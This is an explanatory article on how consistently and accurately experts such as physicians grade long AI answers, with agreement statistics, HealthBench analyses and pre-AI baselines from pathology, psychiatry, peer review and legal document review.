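# How accurately and how consistently experts grade long AI answers

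## What does it mean for an expert's grade to be reliable?

To find out whether a language model's long-form answers are good, developers and researchers pay physicians, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to read and grade them. A long-form answer is an output of several paragraphs or more, or a whole work product, such as a page of medical advice, a legal memorandum, a research summary or a business plan. A program can grade a short exam answer by comparing it with a stored solution, but a long answer has no single short key, and it may be mostly right while one sentence gives the wrong dose.

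Developers use experts' grades in two main ways. On a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, the grades provide either the scores or the standard for checking an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of language models. In training, they steer a model towards the kind of answer that graders approved. In both cases, developers treat the grades as ground truth, the labels that count as correct. The grades can therefore affect many people. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, put the number of people who ask ChatGPT about their health at over 40 million a day.

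### What graders do

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better, or that they are equal. The grader doesn't need an absolute scale, and a strict grader and a lenient one can easily agree, because strictness counts against both outputs alike. But the verdict is only relative, so the better output can still contain a dangerous error.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, and the grader marks each one as met or not met. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics. Its data for studying graders contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each verdict covers one criterion for one response, and usually two physicians grade each case. A rubric narrows what the grader has to decide, but a criterion may still require clinical judgement, and an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the grade.

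Labelling single claims or passages as right or wrong is the most detailed of these tasks. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split each one at its line breaks into about eight passages. The first-round graders, who were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, rated each whole answer for accuracy on a three-point scale, then assessed it passage by passage.

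Grading a whole answer is a poor substitute for checking its claims. The overall ratings correlated only loosely with the errors in the passages (−0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match). When an answer had only one or two passages and every passage contained an error, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate".

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same item. Accuracy is how often a grader's verdict matches a truth established independently of that grader. Agreement is much easier to measure because it requires only a second grader.

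In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement statistics, Artstein and Poesio (2008) treat agreement between graders as a precondition for valid grades. If graders contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the grading scheme does not suit the material. Artstein and Poesio also warn that two graders who agree may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

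Two graders can agree often even when both are usually wrong. Suppose they give yes-or-no verdicts, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% whether p is 0.9 or 0.1. Few experts are wrong nine times in ten overall, but they might be on one kind of item, such as a subtle error in fluent text, and they would then agree as often as graders who are right nine times in ten.

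Something like this happened in Cecil and Freedman's study. At least two first-round graders read each of 1,741 passages that contained a claim. They were unanimous on 1,339 of these, but unanimously found an error in only 6. The researchers then used GPT-5 as an LLM judge to grade the answers. It flagged 389 passages that no first-round grader had flagged, and when medical experts reviewed the disputed passages, they upheld about nine in ten of the model's flags. If those experts were right, many of the unanimous verdicts of no error were wrong.

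### The usual statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Some of that agreement can happen by chance. Two graders who toss coins agree half the time, and with a third option, such as "equal" in a pairwise comparison, random graders agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher when most items fall in one category. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items fall in one category. Graders who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

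Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Here Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. To find Ae, one multiplies the two graders' rates of using each verdict, then adds the products across all verdicts. Kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

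Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from the pooled verdicts of all the graders. It works with any number of graders and with missing verdicts, and it can count a split between "minor error" and "major error" as less serious than a split between "no error" and "major error". Someone has to choose how much weight each kind of split gets, and Artstein and Poesio note that different choices give different alphas for the same data.

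For numerical scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Roughly, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance from grading error)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several versions, which can give very different values for the same grades. Suppose one grader gives three answers the scores 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 1, 3 and 5. The "consistency" ICC is 1 because both graders rank and space the answers identically. The "absolute agreement" ICC, which counts the two-point gap as error, is about 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency ICC above the absolute agreement ICC indicates a systematic difference between graders.

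An ICC also depends on whether it describes one grader or the mean of several. If a single grader's ICC is 0.5, the mean of two such graders has an ICC of about 0.67. The ICC falls when the outputs are closer in quality, even if the graders are just as careful, because real differences in quality then account for less of the variation in grades.

Researchers often label these numbers with words. In the most common scheme, from Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The cut-offs are conventions and don't indicate how much error a given use can tolerate.

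### One hundred passages

Suppose two graders check the same 100 passages from long answers for errors. Each grader flags 10 passages, including 2 that both flag. That leaves 8 that only the first grader flagged, 8 that only the second flagged, and 82 that neither flagged. The graders agree on 2 + 82 = 84 passages, or 84%.

Two graders who each flagged a tenth of the passages at random would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. With observed agreement of 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Alpha is almost the same, at 0.12.

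Rare errors produce this pattern because nearly all of the agreement comes from passages that neither grader flagged, and two graders flagging the same number of passages at random would have left nearly as many unflagged by both. If each grader had flagged 50 passages, with 42 in common, agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

This example resembles real grading data. Cecil and Freedman paired the first-round verdicts on each passage. Both graders saw an error in 2% of the pairs, neither did in 82%, and they differed in 16%. Agreement was 85%, and alpha was about 0.15.

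*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports an even sharper contrast in one small study, in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84.2% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was only 0.042. Almost every trial had randomised individuals. Trials were more evenly split between good and poor quality, and the evaluators agreed on quality 87.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.735.

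Statisticians disagree about how to interpret such cases. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out one objection to kappa, that graders may agree on the common verdict because they correctly recognise the common case, and kappa gives them no credit for that. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that uses a different model of chance agreement. For the 100 passages, AC1 is about 0.80, compared with 0.11 for kappa.

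That is a large gap for the same set of verdicts, and AC1 is not obviously the better measure. Zec and colleagues suspected that their evaluators had called so many trials "parallel", the standard design, partly because they lacked the expertise to recognise rarer designs. Agreement of that kind also raises AC1. For a reader concerned about missed errors, the plain counts may be more useful than any coefficient. When one of the two graders flags a passage, the other flags it only one time in five.

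None of these figures says how many errors both graders missed. The same 100 pairs of verdicts fit very different truths:

| Where the real errors are | Accuracy of each grader | Recall of each grader | Errors both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2 passages both flagged | 92% | 100% | 0 |
| All 18 passages that either flagged | 92% | 56% | 0 |
| Those 18, plus 32 that neither flagged | 60% | 20% | 32 |

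Recall here is the share of the errors present that a grader finds. Agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.11 in every row. Statisticians can estimate how many errors nobody found, but only with further assumptions about how the graders search.

### Finding out who is right

To measure graders' accuracy, researchers need a way to establish what is true that doesn't depend on the graders' own verdicts. One way is to plant errors in a correct text, such as a wrong dose or date, and count how many a grader finds. Researchers have also done this with claims in research reports. The share of planted errors found is the grader's recall, provided that the planted statements are actually false.

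Planted errors may be cruder or subtler than the errors a model makes unprompted, so a grader's recall may differ between the two. A prompt designed to make a chatbot introduce a factual error may also fail to produce one. Cecil and Freedman used such a prompt, and in 35 passages where they expected an error, nobody had marked one. They sent these passages for review instead of simply scoring them as misses, which seems right.

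That review is an example of adjudication, in which a second-stage reviewer decides items that earlier graders, or a grader and a model, judged differently. It deals with errors that models actually make, but adjudicators normally see only the disputed items. In Cecil and Freedman's study, 95% of the 834 passages under review were disagreements, so the review would have missed most errors that every grader and the LLM judge had overlooked.

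The adjudicators also read the earlier comments from graders and the model before they reached a verdict. Some medical experts who at first saw no error then decided there was one. A good comment may have pointed out something they overlooked, or a persuasive but mistaken one may have misled them, and the change of verdict alone doesn't show which.

Adjudicators also disagree and are sometimes unsure, so an adjudicated label is better described as a more careful opinion than as the truth. When two medical experts reviewed the same passage, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.05. The alpha is low partly because of the imbalance described above, here in the opposite direction, as most passages in the pool contained errors. In 12% of their initial judgements, the medical experts said they would need to do more research to decide.

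An outside record depends least on opinion. A case-law database can show whether a case cited in a brief exists, but somebody still has to read the case and judge whether it supports the argument. Medicine has fewer such clean records. Cecil and Freedman came nearest with a second set of adjudicators, fact-checkers who had to find published evidence for their verdicts. Two fact-checkers gave the same verdict on the same passage only 67% of the time. Cecil and Freedman suggest that medical experts may also draw on clinical nuance that is less available in published sources.

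### Three kinds of noise

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides unwanted variation in professional judgement into three kinds. Level noise is a difference in how strict graders are overall. Pattern noise is a difference in how graders react to particular cases. For example, one physician might mark down answers that omit a referral, while another marks down answers that sound too certain. Occasion noise is variation within one grader, who might pass an answer in the morning and fail the same answer late in the day.

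Each kind of noise needs a different measurement. Comparing graders' average scores on the same set of items reveals level noise. Occasion noise shows up only when the same grader scores the same item twice, preferably without noticing the repeat. Pattern noise is the disagreement that remains after accounting for the other two. An error that every grader misses every time adds to none of them, so a panel could have no noise and still be inaccurate.

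Borgohain and Mariathas applied this scheme to the HealthBench verdicts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in met/not-met verdicts, which they interpreted as level noise. The criterion's identity accounted for 15.8%. They attributed the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise together.

The first figure means that a few harsh or lenient physicians cannot explain much of the disagreement. The last is probably too high as a measure of noise, because their model has no separate term for the response under review. The remainder therefore also includes real differences in quality, where one response met the criterion and another did not. A rough correction starts from the rate at which pairs of graders disagree, which Borgohain and Mariathas put at about 22%. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance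 is 0.18, so noise of all kinds would make up about three-fifths of it. The data cannot show how much of that is occasion noise, because each physician graded a given case only once.

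## How well did experts agree, and how many errors did they catch, before AI?

Before language models, researchers had already measured how consistently doctors, scientists and lawyers judged one another's work. Those measurements are a baseline for later studies of how experts grade AI answers. For example, 75% agreement among physicians on AI answers would be alarming if they used to agree on 95% of comparable cases, but unremarkable if they used to agree on 70%.

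### Slides and scans

A biopsy slide is a small, fixed object that a pathologist has to put in one of a few categories. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested 115 practising pathologists in eight US states. Each independently diagnosed 60 slides from a pool of 240, which gave 6,900 readings. The four categories were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three specialists in breast pathology set the reference diagnoses by reading every slide independently and then settling their differences in meetings.

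The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of readings. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for DCIS, but only 48% for atypia. When they misclassified atypia, they were about twice as likely to choose a milder category as a more serious one.

The reference diagnoses were themselves opinions, and the three specialists who made them were unanimous on only 75% of the slides before conferring. Elmore and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patient outcomes better than the participants' categories do. They tested whether the choice of reference mattered, using the 17 slides on which the panel had initially been split and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. The results changed little when they substituted the participants' diagnosis or excluded those slides.

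The test was also deliberately hard. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US patient-safety website, repeats the caution that this may have inflated the error rate. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but makes up 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice, while invasive cancer made up 10% of the slides and nearly a quarter of biopsies. If the test had used the proportions found in practice, the same success rates for each diagnosis would have given an overall match of roughly 85%. The pathologists also saw only one slide per case and could not order further stains or ask a colleague.

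The pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel in 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder. Pathologists who saw 20 or more breast cases a week matched the panel only somewhat more often (80%) than those who saw fewer than five (72%).

Much of this disagreement may come from individual pathologists reading the same slide differently at different times, rather than from settled differences of opinion. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new imaging method, cites earlier research in which pathologists reread the same biopsy material six months after their first report. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia. Elmore's participants matched the panel at similar rates.

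*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016), a review of the field, gives an everyday rate of errors and discrepancies of 3–5% of the examinations that radiologists report, but many studies that looked for problems found far higher rates. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, for example, compared trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans with consultants' final reports and found discrepancies in 14%, with major ones in 6%. The trainees were less experienced than the consultants, so these figures don't measure how much two fully trained radiologists differ.

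A discrepancy is also not always an error. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* points out that a reading is an error only if it is wrong when compared with a suitable reference standard. The CT study compared the trainees' readings only with the consultants' reports.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) gives written criteria for each diagnosis. Before the fifth edition appeared, its developers tested whether clinicians who used the criteria would reach the same diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes these trials, which took place at eleven academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any previous diagnosis. They interviewed in their usual way, then completed a computer checklist of symptoms.

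For major depressive disorder, the pooled kappa was 0.28 both in adults and in children and adolescents. At the four adult sites that tested it, kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. Agreement on generalised anxiety disorder was lower, at 0.20. Clinicians agreed much more often about post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67) and major neurocognitive disorder, the category that covers dementia (0.78).

The trial report links the disagreement about depression to patients who met the criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder in the same patient, while another might decide that post-traumatic stress disorder accounted for all the symptoms. They would disagree about three of the four diagnoses even if they had noticed exactly the same symptoms. Vague criteria are not an obvious explanation, because the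 manual had long listed explicit criteria for depression and the fifth edition had not changed them.

The patient could also give different answers in the two interviews, which would lower kappa even if the clinicians made no mistakes. The reliability tests for the previous edition often avoided this by having two clinicians watch the same videotaped interview. They also used selected patients and highly trained interviewers, and the developers of the fifth edition expected lower agreement from the start. Two people grading one AI answer are like the clinicians watching the same videotape, because the text doesn't change between readings.

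Diagnoses can still differ between interviews when the questions are fixed. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers asked 60 people standardised questions twice, about nine days apart. Agreement was highest for post-traumatic stress disorder (kappa 0.90) and lowest for social anxiety disorder (0.30). *Navigating young minds*, a study of a Greek interview schedule for children, reports a kappa of 0.84 and raw agreement of 85% for major depression, from only 18 interviews. Those two figures are inconsistent for a yes-or-no diagnosis, because 85% agreement could not give a kappa much above 0.70.

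Researchers also label similar levels of agreement differently. The developers of the field trials called a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good". In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results were out, critics pointed out that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor", and they thought psychiatry was taking a step backward by accepting such values.

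### Journal and conference reviewers

Peer review resembles the grading of long AI answers because a reviewer reads many pages of argument and evidence and forms an overall judgement, usually without an answer key. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of reviewer agreement, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that differences between manuscripts accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings.

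Even these figures may be too high. Studies with more manuscripts reported lower agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tended to be published only when agreement was high. When they used a model that gives large studies more weight, the mean intraclass correlation fell to 0.23.

Agreement did not differ significantly between disciplines, or between reviewers who knew the authors' names and reviewers who did not. This counts against the idea that agreement is low mainly in the "softer" subjects. But this part of the analysis had only 44 coefficients, including three from economics and law, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

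*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* disputes that reviewers agree so poorly. It found that reviewers for the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International* agreed well about acceptance but not about rejection. It also argues that Cohen's kappa makes peer review look worse than it is, and favors alternatives such as Gwet's coefficient. The previous section describes the same dispute over rare errors. A different coefficient doesn't help an editor who needs reviewers to agree on what to reject.

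In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two independent committees review the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 experiment covered 10% of submissions, and that the committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of those papers. In both years, about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

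The two figures for 2021 are compatible because the committees rejected most papers. Out of 100 papers, each committee would accept about 23. Both would accept the same 11 or 12, and each would accept another 11 or 12 that the other rejected. Committees that accepted 23 papers at random would have only about five in common, so the decisions were far from random. Still, a paper that one committee accepted had roughly an even chance with the other.

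In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the 2014 programme chairs revisited their experiment and attributed the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments. Differences in strictness do not seem to be the main cause, because the chairs had already calibrated the scores during the conference to correct for how reviewers used the scale. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary. Perhaps a stricter cut-off leaves committees choosing among strong papers that different reviewers like for different reasons.

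Some researchers think low agreement between reviewers is good. Bornmann and colleagues quote one who says too much agreement is a sign that the editor has picked redundant reviewers, and another who argues that a panel with varied views may be more competent. This defence is reasonable when an editor wants to know whether a paper is interesting, but weaker when the editor wants to find errors of method. If a specialist and a generalist notice different flaws, the editor gains from having both reports, but each report on its own is incomplete.

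### Errors planted in manuscripts

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish. In the experiment, published in 1998, they sent the paper to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. On average the reviewers commented on two of the eight errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number found. Some reviewers didn't know they were in a study, so taking part in an experiment doesn't fully explain the low numbers.

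Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, applied the same idea on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent everyone the same three papers over the course of the study. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in one paper, 2.71 in another and 3.0 in the last, a recall of about 29% to 33%. Training made little difference.

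Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. It is a strong reason to reject a paper, because the groups in the trial may have differed before treatment began. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall.

When reviewers find only 30% of errors, their agreement is also misleading, because most of it comes from missing the same errors. If two reviewers each find 30% independently, both find 9% of the errors and both miss 49%, so they agree on 58%. Together they find 51%. If some errors are hard for everyone, as seems likely, the reviewers miss more of the same errors and a second reviewer adds less.

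These experiments probably understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer can notice a flaw without reporting it. But reviewers don't seem to do better with flaws that authors made themselves. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Those deficiencies were mostly missing information, and looking for that is different from looking for a faulty method.

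### Lawyers and relevant documents

In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery. Lawyers may have to mark hundreds of thousands of emails and files as relevant or not. In a 2010 paper, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot tested how consistent this work is. They had two new teams review 5,000 documents from a collection that lawyers had already reviewed for a US Justice Department inquiry into Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI.

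The new teams agreed with the original decisions on about 76% and 72% of the documents, and with each other on 70%. Most of this agreement was about which documents were irrelevant. Both new teams marked only 28% of the documents that at least one of them marked as relevant. The original lawyers had marked about a tenth of the sample as relevant, while the new teams marked 24% and 29%. Yet each new team left out about half of the documents that the original lawyers had chosen.

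Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack studied documents from a public evaluation of legal search methods in 2012 and concluded that most disagreements about relevance were human error rather than differences of opinion. They argued that a document usually either met the definition of relevance or didn't, and that one of the reviewers had misapplied it. If they are right, much of the inconsistency in document review comes from lapses in attention and in applying the definition, as with the pathologists who could not repeat their own readings. Debating the standards for longer would do little to reduce it.

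### What went with high agreement

Experts agreed most when a case was far from a boundary. Pathologists agreed more on invasive cancer, which is at one end of the diagnostic scale, than on atypia, which is in the middle, where they can be wrong in either direction. A conference committee choosing the best 5% of papers would face the same difficulty, because the cutoff would fall among good papers.

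Explicit criteria seem to help when each one concerns something a reader can find in the text. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers used an online checklist to judge whether 120 reports of randomised trials contained the information they should. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process did, despite having less experience. But it is much easier to check whether a report describes how patients were assigned than to judge whether the method of assignment was sound. Even with explicit criteria, clinicians diagnosing depression can agree on every item and still disagree about which of several diagnoses the items support.

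Agreement was also higher when the same people judged many comparable items. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial in which a few paid expert readers each rated every grant proposal in their part of the field. When averaged over about four readers, ratings of the researchers had a reliability of 0.88. That implies about 0.63 for one reader, well above the 0.34 for ordinary journal reviewers, although rating a researcher's record may be easier than rating a manuscript. Similarly, one expert often grades several models' answers to the same benchmark question.

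### How far the figures carry over

The raw percentages from these fields mean different things, although they look alike, and kappa makes them somewhat more comparable. The kappa values below for biopsies, conference papers and legal documents come from applying the usual formula to the published counts and percentages.

| Study | Verdict | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
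| Elmore and colleagues | Four tissue categories | One pathologist and a panel | 75% | 0.66 |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | Accept or reject a paper | Two committees | 77% | about 0.35 |
| *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* | Major depression in adults | Two clinicians | – | 0.28 |
| Roitblat and colleagues | Document relevant or not | Two teams | 70% | about 0.24 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | Reviewers' recommendations | Two or more reviewers | – | 0.17 |

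The pathologists and the conference committees had almost the same raw agreement, but the pathologists' kappa was 0.66 and the committees' was about 0.35. The kappas differ because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is higher for the committees. Two committees that each reject more than three-quarters of papers would agree on about 65% of them by chance, while pathologists sorting slides into four categories, three of them common, would agree on 28%.

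Even the kappas are not strictly comparable. A committee's decision combines several reviewers' judgments, which should make it more consistent than one reviewer's recommendation. A panel that has discussed a slide is likewise more consistent than a pathologist working alone, so two ordinary pathologists might well agree with each other less than the table suggests. The mix of cases also affects the kappa in every study, as the high share of atypia in Elmore's test shows.

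Grading a three-page answer also takes many more judgements than grading a slide. Suppose the answer makes 20 claims and two graders agree on each claim 95% of the time, independently. They would agree on all 20 only 36% of the time. Whether their final grades differ depends on how the answer is scored. If any error means failure, one disputed claim can lead one grader to pass the answer and the other to fail it. If they score their overall impression on a three-point scale, they may give the same score while disagreeing about several claims.

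The *BMJ* experiments are the most relevant baseline for missed errors, because the reviewers had to find unmarked faults in long technical prose. But their recall of roughly 25% to 33% should not be used to predict recall on AI answers. The reviewers were looking for flaws in research design, which a reader often has to infer from what a paper leaves out. A wrong dose in medical advice is stated on the page, and a physician who knows the right dose may catch it at once. On the other hand, reviewers know the standard structure of a trial report and where its weak points usually are, while an AI answer may have no such structure.

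Grading the overall quality of an AI health answer is similar to a task physicians have long done, which is assessing the quality of care that other physicians gave, without any single correct result to compare it with. Bornmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 studies of such assessments, in which the mean kappa was 0.31.

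## How often do physicians agree when they grade AI health answers?

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and outside researchers have since analysed its physicians' individual verdicts. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. Some are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to expose a model's weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote rubrics with 48,562 different criteria. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) lists seven themes, including emergency referrals, seeking context and responding under uncertainty. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following.

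Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a rubric lists three good features worth 9, 7 and 5 points, and one fault worth −8. A response with the 9-point and 5-point features and the fault scores (9 + 5 − 8) / 21, or 0.29. If another grader doesn't see the fault, the same response scores 0.67.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, does the routine grading. To test it and other model graders, OpenAI had physicians grade some of the same responses, which produced the 60,896 verdicts described in the first section. Those verdicts cover only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so they can't be used to measure how well physicians agree on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

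### Marking one criterion

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations. It cites a HealthBench conversation in Brazilian Portuguese in which a user describes acute chest pain. One criterion gives 9 points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers.

Hisada and colleagues translated the case into Japanese, collected 54 responses from 18 models, and had a model grade them. None of the responses met a word-for-word translation of the criterion, because Japan's ambulance number is 119. When the criterion named 119 instead, 48 met it. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, but didn't state the number.

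A physician who reads the criterion literally would fail those six, as the model grader did. Another might pass them because anyone in Japan who decides to call an ambulance probably knows the number. The two could disagree even though both understood the response and the medicine.

### The rate of disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the HealthBench verdicts into 29,511 cases, each a single response judged on a single criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Two physicians who marked the same case agreed about 78% of the time.

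Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of verdicts, so two graders who used "met" that often at random would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.38. Kappa is that high partly because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Among responses judged on the same criterion, the variance figures below imply a kappa closer to 0.3. Earlier studies of physicians judging other physicians' care had a mean kappa of 0.31, so physicians don't seem unusually inconsistent when they grade AI answers.

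Physicians agreed much less often on failures. When one physician marked a criterion as not met, the other did the same only about half the time. Disagreement ranged from 19% on criteria about hedging to 30% on criteria about seeking context.

### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas first modelled each verdict, coded 1 for met and 0 for not met, as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

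This model produced the shares of variance given in the first section: 2.4% for the physician, 15.8% for the criterion and 81.8% for the remainder, which includes real differences in quality as well as disagreement. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marked "met" about 7 percentage points more often. Physicians marked a criterion "met" about 17 points more often if it was one standard deviation easier than average.

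Differences in leniency account for only a small share of the variance, which is why removing unusual graders barely reduces disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Making all 186 physicians equally strict would lower disagreement by about 0.9 points, from 22% to 21%, because leniency contributes 0.0043 to the within-case variance and the rate of disagreement is twice the within-case variance.

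They then tested what predicts disagreement between physicians. The criterion being graded explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the model. Physicians disagreed somewhat more on criteria that called for a value judgement, but the wording and length measures together explained only about 1% of the variation. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A statistical model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

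Grading within a physician's apparent specialty had no detectable effect on agreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that their test could easily have missed a real one. A language model assigned a specialty to each conversation, and they inferred each physician's specialty from the conversations that physician graded most. Physicians' cases were only loosely concentrated in one specialty (0.42, where 1 would mean a single specialty).

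A more serious limit is that 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. With so few, a one-to-one split can come from a case that would divide physicians evenly or from one where only one in ten would dissent. Ten graders per case would make these easier to tell apart. Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest that physicians grading the same answer differently on different occasions might make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They had no repeat gradings, so they base this estimate on pathologists rereading biopsies, which is a rather different task.

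### Middling answers

Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" verdicts as a measure of a response's quality. Physicians disagreed most often about middling responses and less often about better or worse ones. The disagreement rate was 38.5% where fewer than half of the verdicts were "met" and 1.9% where more than 94% were.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that almost any physician will accept a response that lists the warning signs clearly, while a vague mention will satisfy only some. Two physicians will disagree half the time if each has a 50% chance of passing a response, but less than 10% of the time if each has a 95% chance.

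But the same verdicts were used to measure both quality and disagreement. When two physicians split on a case, its pass rate is 50%, and when they agree, it is 0% or 100%. Disagreement would therefore peak at middling quality even if the physicians graded at random. Borgohain and Mariathas repeated the analysis with a quality measure that left out the case in question. The relationship remained, but the share of disagreement it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, and they warn that some circularity may remain. The two rates above are also of little use for judging agreement on very bad responses, because the group below one half includes middling ones too.

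Better evidence comes from *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each case. Two separate groups of physicians marked the same responses. Their agreement fell below a low-agreement threshold in about 6% of cases for the three models whose responses produced the most agreement, and in 28% for two other models. Physicians had trouble with these low-agreement cases, as pathologists did with atypia. The responses were often broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug.

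### Missing context and medical uncertainty

One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself has no settled answer. In HealthBench they didn't. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
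|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio of 2.55 compares the odds that physicians disagree when context is missing with the odds when there is no uncertainty. The odds are 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39, with missing context and 0.15 with no uncertainty. The rate of disagreement itself roughly doubles.

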